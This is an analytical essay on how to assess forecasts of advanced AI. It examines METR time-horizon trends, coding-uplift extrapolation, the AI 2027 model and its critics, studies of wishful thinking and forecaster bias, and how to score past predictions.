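Daniel Kokotajlo moved from the bottom right of this table to the top left in a single quarter. He had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months and a target of three years for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers. In April he changed these to 4 months and one year. In the table, the Automated Coder then arrives about 23 months earlier, with 16 of those months due to the faster pace and about 6 due to the lower target. He supported the faster pace with new measurements, but he lowered the target "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a Claude model, so more than a quarter of the change comes from his impression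 of one model.

A mistake about the present horizon shifts the predicted date less than a mistake about the pace, which applies to every doubling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical error had cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is a third of a doubling, which delays the date by under six weeks. When METR (2026) revised its pool of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. Over 9.4 doublings, this brings the date forward by six months.

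*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses much longer tasks than the old set, which had become unreliable above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a work-week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this is the 50 per cent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, then it is 40 hours now and 5.6 doublings short of a work-year, which it would reach in about 20 months, in July 2028.

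That isn't comparable with the table, which used 80 per cent success. GPT-5 gives a rough idea of the difference. Its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so its 50 per cent horizon was about five and a half times as long. If the same ratio held today, the 80 per cent horizon would be a little over 7 hours and would reach a work-year by April 2029. Seven months of new data have therefore moved the mid-2029 estimate by only a month or two, while the choice between 50 and 80 per cent success moves it by nearly nine months.

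Someone who needs 99 per cent success will have to wait longer. If METR's curve kept its shape up to 99 per cent, today's horizon at that level would be under ten minutes, and the horizon would reach a work-year around the start of 2031. These figures are only a guide to the size of the effect. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

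### Whether any horizon amounts to the threshold

All these calculations assume that an AI with a one-year time horizon could replace a company's programmers. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does.

The tasks in METR's older set have clear goals, and a computer can mark them. Most jobs aren't like that. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. Its November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than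 people did. One likely reason for these weaker results is that companies improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to a choice of research direction that may take a year to prove right or wrong.

Evidence from inside the AI companies is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives figures on the company's own agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They managed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Any single time horizon for "research" averages over differences of that size.

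*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have been extending the wrong trend line. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

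A factor of 33 is only five doublings, so at four months each it puts a forecast off by 20 months. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, is more serious, because the gap will keep widening if real work has a longer doubling time. But four months is a short record, and an 80 per cent horizon is hard to measure reliably on real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or an instruction nobody could follow, no task length reaches 80 per cent and the horizon collapses. Naam replies to this and other objections in an addendum. He also has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

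Epoch AI tested models directly by giving them its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title were the top scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

An author who insists on a one-year horizon may also predict too late a date. A company doesn't need an agent that can finish a year-long project alone if its engineers, or other agents, can divide the project into week-long pieces.

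Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. The forecasters are much surer of this target than of any time horizon, but the starting value is now in doubt. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, and autumn 2027 if it starts at 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported.

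### Whether the pattern would survive a different history

A trend line through past data gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line does. It sees no sign of the slowing that would point to an S-shaped curve, but the early part of an S looks just like an exponential, and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, often points out that a baby who doubles its weight in its first five months would weigh a trillion pounds by about age fifteen if it kept doubling at that rate. We reject that forecast because we know how children grow, which we could not have learned from the early weights alone.

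When nobody understands the cause of a trend well enough to say when it will stop, Armstrong and colleagues suggest a "counterfactual resiliency" test. The reader imagines history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. If not, either the pattern depends on accidents or the reader is wrong about the history. Sometimes the exercise reveals an unstated assumption.

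They apply the test to Robin Hanson's argument that the timing of past revolutions, such as farming and industry, indicates when the next is due, and the argument does poorly. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the date of farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or a Europe without large coal reserves might have had a late one. These different dates would have changed Hanson's forecast, even though AI would have been just as hard to build.

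Moore's law does much better. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to think of anything that would break it while modern technological civilisation survives. They allow that removing the free market might, in which case the law has a hidden assumption that the market exists. Their verdict may be a little generous, because chips stayed on schedule only through growing spending on research, as Thorstad's figures show, and a world that wanted fewer computers would presumably have spent less. Steady improvement seems resilient, but the exact two-year doubling seems less so.

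Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" is far broader. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he argued that in any evolutionary process, the time between important events shortens as order increases, because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He applied this to the evolution of life, human technology and computing. The computing part passes the test fairly well. Computing power per dollar kept rising as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on any one invention arriving on time.

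The part of Kurzweil's trend that covers the history of life does not pass this test. Had an asteroid missed the Earth 66 million years ago, large mammals might have appeared much later or never, and the intervals between his milestones would have been different. The milestones were also chosen by humans, who naturally remember more about their own recent past. The long history therefore adds little support to the computing trend. Armstrong and colleagues report that volunteers later judged Kurzweil's dated predictions surprisingly good, but he could have made most of them from the computing trend alone.

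Several companies have pushed METR's trend upwards by different methods, so some kind of rise looks resilient, but the present pace does not. The horizon doubled about every seven months until 2024, then began doubling faster when companies started training models to reason by reinforcement learning. If that idea had come two years later, forecasters in April 2026 would have been using the seven-month doubling time and would have projected a one-work-year horizon for autumn 2031.

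There is also a reason to expect the faster pace to fade. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of training costs, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large one. The November figure of 3.6 months suggests that the pace hasn't slowed yet.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. As late as August 2025 the best 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, so measurements of the pace up to then mostly covered this easier range.

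### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work where people know what to do and need time, money and staff to do it, such as building a railway. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, and the paper's example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Planners can estimate tolerably well how long grind will take, but nobody has a method for predicting when an insight will come. Many AI forecasts extrapolate hardware progress, which is grind, and assume that the insights will arrive in time.

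The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood ones. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Mathematicians had been making slow progress on a related problem, raising the fraction of zeros they could prove to be on the line. Norman Levinson reached a third in 1974, Brian Conrey reached two fifths in 1989, and by this year the record was 41.6 per cent. At that rate, reaching 100 per cent would have taken more than three centuries.

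In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the fraction to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, first in an easier setting and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

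The published proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody has a version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) says that Alpöge tried to produce one and gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

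The 2014 paper was right on the narrow point that nobody could have read the date off a trend, and the obvious trend to use was the wrong one. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros are on the line would not have settled the hypothesis, because 100 per cent of infinitely many zeros still allows exceptions. The failure in August was also little help in predicting the date. A sceptic could have taken it as a sign that the problem was still out of reach, when the proof was three months away.

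The distinction between grind and insight has weakened, though. Seventeen million lines of checked argument look like grind, while the choice of setting and Claude's late suggestion look like insight, but some of that insight came from a machine that anybody with enough computing power can run again. If companies can run thousands of searches for ideas, they still can't say which problem will be solved next, but they may be able to estimate how many will be solved in a year, much as an insurer estimates the number of house fires. So the objection that a forecast depends on a new idea, and that nobody can predict ideas, is weaker than it was in 2014.

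Relying on a future insight is still somewhat doubtful when the goal is general intelligence, because ideas for reaching it are hard to test. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can establish whether a proof is valid, so a machine can discard huge numbers of bad ideas with little computation. No comparable check exists for a new way of training AI to exercise judgement. The evaluations that models designed for METR were useless, which suggests that the lack of such a check matters a lot. When an essay relies on a future insight, a reader should ask how anyone would know that the idea had worked and how long it would take to find out.

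### How the *AI 2027* forecast depended on its curve

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a timeline model. One of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon. In many of its simulated futures the horizon grew "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. *AI 2027* argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because an AI that can manage a month-long project has already learned most of the skills it needs for a longer one.

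That June a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its objections was that AI 2027 gave too little reason for choosing this curve. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting length.

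titotal also objected that the choice of curve overwhelms the other inputs. Applying the curve to the earlier sum shows how. From 3 hours, the horizon reaches one work-year in 25 months instead of 37, and three work-years only two months later. If the starting horizon were 3 seconds, the wait for one work-year would grow by less than 11 months, whereas at a steady 4 months per doubling it would grow by nearly four years. A model that gives almost the same date for an AI that can work for three hours and an AI that can work for three seconds is making very little use of the data.

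The third complaint was about a graph that the scenario's supporters had shared widely, with a smooth superexponential curve running through METR's data points. titotal showed that the model didn't use that curve, and drew several other curves that fitted the same points but led to quite different futures.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and communication problems, promised to fix most of them and offered a $500 bounty in thanks. He didn't accept that these problems overturned the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and he challenged critics to produce a better forecast. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move the authors' median much, but later added that the corrections might move it significantly.

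Both sides could find support in the later data. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes that August, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the superexponential line, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. That forecast was too early, since the horizon was still only 3 hours in April 2026, using the figure above. But a rise from 25 minutes to 3 hours in eight months is a doubling time of under three months, faster than the usual estimates of the trend, so progress was speeding up.

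Around the end of 2025, the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. The new model uses the time horizon to set how much "effective compute", a combination of hardware and better algorithms, an Automated Coder requires. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In August 2026 the group wrote that the time-horizon method "has huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree about how superexponential the trend is "in a way that can lead to vastly different predictions". titotal had made a similar criticism fourteen months earlier.

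By then they had added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative ways to set the requirement, and each author could weight the three methods separately. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and he was 90 per cent sure it would arrive by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. Three people who built the same model together disagreed by forty years about the 90 per cent date, so a reader who sees a single date "from the AI Futures Model" should ask whose inputs produced it.

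### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail made the description less probable but easier to imagine.

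A detailed scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Every step will seem safe to the reader, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If several steps share the same causes, the chance can be higher, though never above 90 per cent.

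Marcus makes this criticism in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, where he calls the scenario a "house of improbable longshots" and compares its appeal to that of the Linda problem. The scenario describes a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more capable than the last, but Marcus thinks it never explains how anybody would build the later ones. When a reader might want to know how Agent-3 works, the story moves to the White House, where the President is being briefed on it. Marcus thinks more highly of the appendix on coding, which he says makes a decent case that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, though he notes that even there the forecasters allow for much later dates.

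To show how the odds multiply, Marcus supposes that the scenario needs eight things to happen, each with a 5 per cent chance, and arrives at about 4 in 100 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Chances of 50 per cent each would give 0.4 per cent, and chances of 90 per cent each would give 43 per cent. He treats the eight events as independent "for simplicity", but each advance in the scenario makes the next more likely, since better AI helps to build better AI. He also moves between saying that a late step would push the timeline back and saying that a failed step would make the scenario fall apart. Many of the steps might merely be late, and a scenario that came true in 2031 would still matter a great deal.

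The authors reply that they described the path they thought most likely and never claimed that the whole path was probable. This is a fair reply to the multiplication, because any detailed account of the next ten years, including one in which AI stalls, has a tiny probability, and anyone writing a scenario has to pick one path. People can also check a specific story, and by August the authors judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed they had described.

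But a most likely path can mislead even when the author has chosen it honestly. Suppose ten independent advances each have a 60 per cent chance of arriving on schedule. The most likely sequence has all ten on time, but its probability is only 0.6 per cent. Typically, about four of them are late. Someone who writes down the likeliest outcome at every step therefore produces a story with no delays, though real projects nearly always have some. This may partly explain why the authors' median dates for human-level AI were later than 2027, the year they thought most likely.

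The remedy is to separate the conclusion from the plot. Most of the details in *AI 2027*, such as the company's name and the order of the political meetings, could turn out differently without affecting whether machines overtake people. A reader can cross out everything the conclusion doesn't need and estimate the chance of each remaining step, given that the earlier ones have happened. The reader can also look for other routes to the same result, because these add to its probability. Marcus allows for such routes when he writes that he can't promise AGI won't arrive within ten years, even though he puts the chance of the scenario's dark ending at practically zero.

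It also helps to write a rival story with a different ending and as many names, dates and scenes as the original. If details such as a troubled President make the rival seem just as convincing, the reader can see how much of the original's persuasiveness came from the writing.

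## Telling whether a wish or an interest shaped the prediction

People who dislike a forecast about AI often say that its author believes what he wants to believe, or says what benefits him. Psychologists have tested whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it, and found that it does, but less consistently than most people assume.

### Desire and prediction in experiments

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. This pattern is consistent with wishful thinking but doesn't prove it, as *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) explains. What people know about a candidate may shape both their preference and their expectation, and some people come to prefer whoever they expect to win. To show that a wish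 caused a belief, a researcher has to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

Most experiments have done this with playing cards. The researcher tells people what share of a pack is marked, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something, then asks whether they expect to draw one. In the first such study, in 1951, only one card in ten was marked in some of the packs. Almost half of the children expected to draw a marked card from these when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. Adults showed a much smaller effect. Krizan and Windschitl combined the later studies:

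| What people had to give | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or level of confidence in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | None (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A probability in a contest or other realistic event | 5 | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations), and very uneven between studies |

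The first effect is large enough to raise the share of people predicting an outcome from 50 to 69 per cent. One explanation is that when half the cards are marked, both answers are equally likely, so people who have to choose pick the one they would like. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) found support for this "biased guessing" in five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions*. People asked for a probability instead can give the share of marked cards.

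An essayist who has to name one year for AGI is in a similar position, and may pick the year they hope for when several seem equally likely. Giving probabilities for several years leaves less room for this. But an AI forecaster can't calculate those probabilities from a pack of cards, so the second row of the table is only weak reassurance.

The prizes in these experiments were mostly small. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people who cared much more, 386 American football fans who predicted each week's results throughout the 17-week 2008 season. The researchers paid them for accuracy. The fans' favourite teams won exactly half of their games on average, but every week the fans picked them to win at least 60 per cent of the time, and the bias persisted after four months of results. It was largest in close games. When the bookmakers' figures gave a fan's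 favourite team an even chance, the fans picked it about 70 per cent of the time.

The pattern remained after Massey and colleagues allowed for how good each team was and how well the fans knew it. Some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty without believing it would win. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole bias, because it extended to teams that people merely liked and was stronger the more they wanted the team to win that week.

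Fear seems to matter more than hope. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 volunteers saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. The volunteers could earn money for correct answers, and their answers couldn't affect the shock, but they were less accurate when the pattern tilted in the direction linked to the shock.

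The threat of losing money had the same effect in the later experiments, and the effect was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. It disappeared when people stood to gain money instead. In the first three experiments, much larger bonuses for correct answers didn't reduce the bias. The bonuses did reduce it in the fourth, where people could take their time and count coloured dots, but only among those who used the chance to become more accurate.

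Forecasting superintelligence shares many of the conditions that made these biases worst. The evidence is ambiguous, the outcome may be wonderful or terrible, and working harder doesn't bring a clear answer. But none of these experiments involved predictions about events decades away, so they make wishful thinking about AI plausible without showing that any particular forecaster is doing it.

### AI just in time for the author

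The Maes-Garreau law is the more specific charge that people predict an exciting technology will arrive about as late as it can while they are still alive to enjoy it. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions about moving human minds into computers, and found that each person's date matched the year they would turn 70. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this story to Kelly, who got it from Rodney Brooks, but nobody kept the data.

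Better data exist for human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, paid for a collection of 257 public predictions, of which 95 gave some kind of date. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) estimated the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Under the Maes-Garreau law, the predicted dates should fall close to the predictors' expected deaths, but only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, came within five years either way.

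AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries from the collection and added some missing predictions, which left 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation in this version between a person's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. If everybody expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, and the correlation would be −1.

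This counts against only one kind of wish. Human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying, but mind uploading could, so the law might still hold for predictions of uploading. And if people of all ages simply want AI soon, the correlation wouldn't show it. AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. This would help, but it would have the same weakness as the figures for Roosevelt and Hoover, because a third factor, such as a high opinion of engineers, could produce both beliefs.

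### Always about twenty years away

The data gave more support to another old joke about AI, that it is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had a similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and retires before anybody can prove the forecast wrong. That would be self-interest rather than wishful thinking, since the forecaster needn't want AI.

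The cluster also has more ordinary explanations, such as how Armstrong converted the predictions into single years. Few of them named one, so he took the midpoint whenever somebody gave a range. He had to decide whether phrases like "within forty years" gave a range or an end date. If he read that phrase as a range, it became a prediction of twenty years.

Another possible cause is that some predictions are never recorded. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. Someone collecting predictions from all ten books will find only the early dates. Survey results fit this explanation. Surveys reach people who might not have volunteered an opinion, and AI Impacts found that they gave dates roughly a decade later than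 public statements by similar people, though about half of the surveys it compared showed no clear difference.

None of this explains the boldest recent forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, so they will have to face the result within about a year. They may have been biased in other ways, but not by the prospect of retiring before their forecast could be checked.

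### A misread spreadsheet column

The 2012 paper's most striking finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, resulted from a mistake. The finding had suggested that expertise in AI was no help in making these predictions. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, explained the mistake in 2016 on the AI Impacts blog.

The public spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts, but it had eight columns recording how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one was headed "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, the same numbers as the experts and non-experts in the paper. But the mark seems to have meant that a prediction rested on expert judgement without further reasons. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could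 count as an expert.

The paper counted Marcus Hutter, a well-known AI researcher, as a non-expert. It listed Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and two others as both experts and non-experts, so it was partly comparing people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error.

Armstrong then recalculated the waiting times using AI Impacts' four groups, which sort people by their work. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000.

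| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, and the medians for futurists and for others come from only six people each, but the groups' predictions clearly differ. People working on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did.

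AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how AGI researchers' predictions could be too early even if none of them is wishful. Suppose a thousand students make honest guesses about when AGI will arrive, some too early and some too late. Those who think it is close have the most reason to spend their careers on it. If they become the AGI researchers, the field's average guess will be too early.

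AGI researchers could also predict earlier dates than other people because they know more, and AI Impacts admits that this is hard to rule out. It thought at the time that selection bias was probably making the recorded predictions too optimistic by decades. At the end of 2026, the AGI researchers' median prediction of 2033 looks much less rash than it did then.

Surveys avoid part of the problem. Grace and colleagues chose whom to ask rather than relying on people who wanted to make public statements, and they checked for bias in who responded. But they could not correct for the fact that these people had chosen to work in AI.

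### Money, reputation and power

The heads of AI companies have an interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because investors pay more for a company that seems close to it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers these leaders too optimistic but warns against ignoring them. They see the next systems before anyone else does, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. A reader should therefore weigh their inside knowledge as well as their motive to exaggerate.

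Critics have interests too. A writer known for saying that AI is overrated gets invitations to say it again, and would find it embarrassing to stop. Researchers who study the present harms of AI compete for grants and attention with those who study human extinction, and benefit if extinction seems remote. These are ordinary professional pressures and don't imply anybody is dishonest.

Some writers explain predictions about thinking machines entirely by the interests of the people making them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that by warning of a catastrophe, company leaders present themselves as the only people fit to prevent it, which attracts money and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by software. He also describes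 how OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had invested 13 billion dollars, offered to hire them.

That episode is decent evidence about who had power at OpenAI, but not about when superintelligence will arrive. O'Sullivan says the fundamental question is not whether AGI is coming but "who benefits from making us believe it is". A reader may care about both questions, but knowing who benefits from the belief doesn't show whether AGI is coming.

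His theory is also very hard to refute, because it treats both promises of wonders and warnings of disaster as ways for an executive to bring in investment. To make it testable, he would have to describe what a sincere warning from an AI company would look like. One of his arguments does bear on when human-level AI will arrive: people have been promising it within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. That argument rests on the forecasters' record and would be just as good if nobody had made money from the promises.

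In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) criticizes both the people who make predictions and the arguments they give. Grba suggests that engineers' taste for science fiction may be a sign of emotional immaturity, which has no bearing on whether their predictions are right. Grba also objects that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* never explains how a superintelligence would come about. This objection is much better because readers can check it against the book. It may be wrong, since even O'Sullivan, who is no admirer, says that Bostrom sorts the possible routes to superintelligence into categories.

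### Forecasters who dread what they predict

Several of the people who expect superintelligence soonest think it could kill everyone. "Wishful" is an odd word for someone who predicts a disaster and hopes to be wrong. If Engelmann and colleagues' results carry over to AI, fear should make people slower to recognise a threat, so they would predict later dates. On that view, the people most at risk of wishful thinking, probably including many readers, are those who find superintelligence frightening and conclude that it must be a long way off.

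Dread can distort a forecast in other ways. Some people expect the worst so that it will hurt less if it happens. Engelmann and colleagues discuss this "defensive pessimism", but in their experiments with shocks and losses it was weaker than the wish for good news. People who have given up a career to warn about AI also have something to lose if the danger turns out to be distant. They can want humanity to be safe and still find it painful to learn that they were wrong.

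It is more useful to ask what the author would find hard to give up than what the author hopes will happen. An enthusiast may be attached to the prospect of a cure for ageing, and a campaigner or professional sceptic to the forecast itself.

### How much a motive should count

An author's motive for predicting AGI by 2030 affects how much we learn from the prediction, but not whether AGI arrives by then. Suppose you give AGI within three years a 20 per cent chance, and the head of an AI company announces that it will happen. You think they would announce this 90 per cent of the time if AGI really were that close, and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, because the company needs investors. The announcement should raise your estimate only from 20 to about 22 per cent.

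Suppose an engineer at the company, with nothing to gain, tells you the same thing. You think the engineer would say so 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. Your estimate should rise to 60 per cent.

The executive's motive meant the announcement provided almost no evidence, but it gave you no reason to lower your estimate below 20 per cent. If the executive instead told investors that AGI was twenty years away, that would be stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic, because it would go against the executive's interest.

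A motive should reduce your trust only in the parts of an essay that rest on the author's word. If a company publishes a proof that a computer can check, its need for money doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. That need does matter when the company reports how much faster AI makes its own staff, because outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A motive is also a good reason to look for what the author left out, since a selection of true facts can easily mislead people.

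### Tests to try on an essay

When an author has a known interest, a reader can imagine that someone with the opposite interest wrote the essay. For example, a company's claim about its own models can be read as though a rival had made it, and a sceptic's list of failures as though it came from the company that built the system. Any sentence that becomes more or less convincing when the author changes needs support from another source.

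**A reader can ask what would change the author's mind.** A useful answer names something people could observe, and roughly when. Vinge gave one when he said that computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s if the Singularity wasn't coming. "If progress stopped" is too vague, because the author can always find some progress somewhere. An essay without a useful answer isn't necessarily wishful, but it gives readers less to check.

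**Over a long period, an unbiased forecaster's revisions should go in both directions.** Forecasters who can tell which way they will revise next should have revised already. A few revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of bias. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved earlier twice between the end of 2025 and August 2026, but two revisions would match half the time if surprises were equally likely in either direction. In August his group also changed its model in a way that made very fast takeoffs less likely, which is a move in the other direction.

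Biased forecasters can pass this test. The football fans studied by Massey and colleagues learned from results over the season and got better at telling which games their favourite team would win. They still picked it too often, because they were adjusting from a starting point that was too high. An author can likewise respond sensibly to every new piece of evidence and still predict dates that are several years too early each time.

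When an essay makes several predictions, readers can compare those the author wants to come true with those the author doesn't. The researchers could see the fans' bias because they had predictions about other teams for comparison. If an author expects AI to design new medicines within three years but thinks it will take decades to design new poisons, the two tasks are similar enough that the author should explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as safeguards that block one kind of request.

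## Scoring forecasters on what they said before

An author's earlier predictions are usually a better guide than the author's motives, because a reader can compare them with what happened. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, and forecasters who mark their own work can be very generous. A few rules help:

- Use the words the author first published. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people misremember their failed predictions as successes, so a later explanation of what the author really meant shouldn't count.
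- Let outsiders judge, and hide the author's name from them if possible.
- Count predictions that are too vague to judge separately. Treating them as hits flatters the author, and treating them as misses is unfair.
- Compare the author with a simple rival, such as "nothing will change" or "the present trend will continue".

The last rule is the easiest to forget. Someone who predicts every January that no asteroid will destroy a city that year will have an excellent record, but it takes no skill because such impacts are so rare.

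### Marking a 7 per cent forecast

The Brier score measures how far an author's stated probability was from the outcome. It is the square of the difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, graded his own predictions in October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He says he had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. His score is therefore (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got for a forecast of 50 per cent. If the deadline had passed without a solution, he would have scored 0.005.

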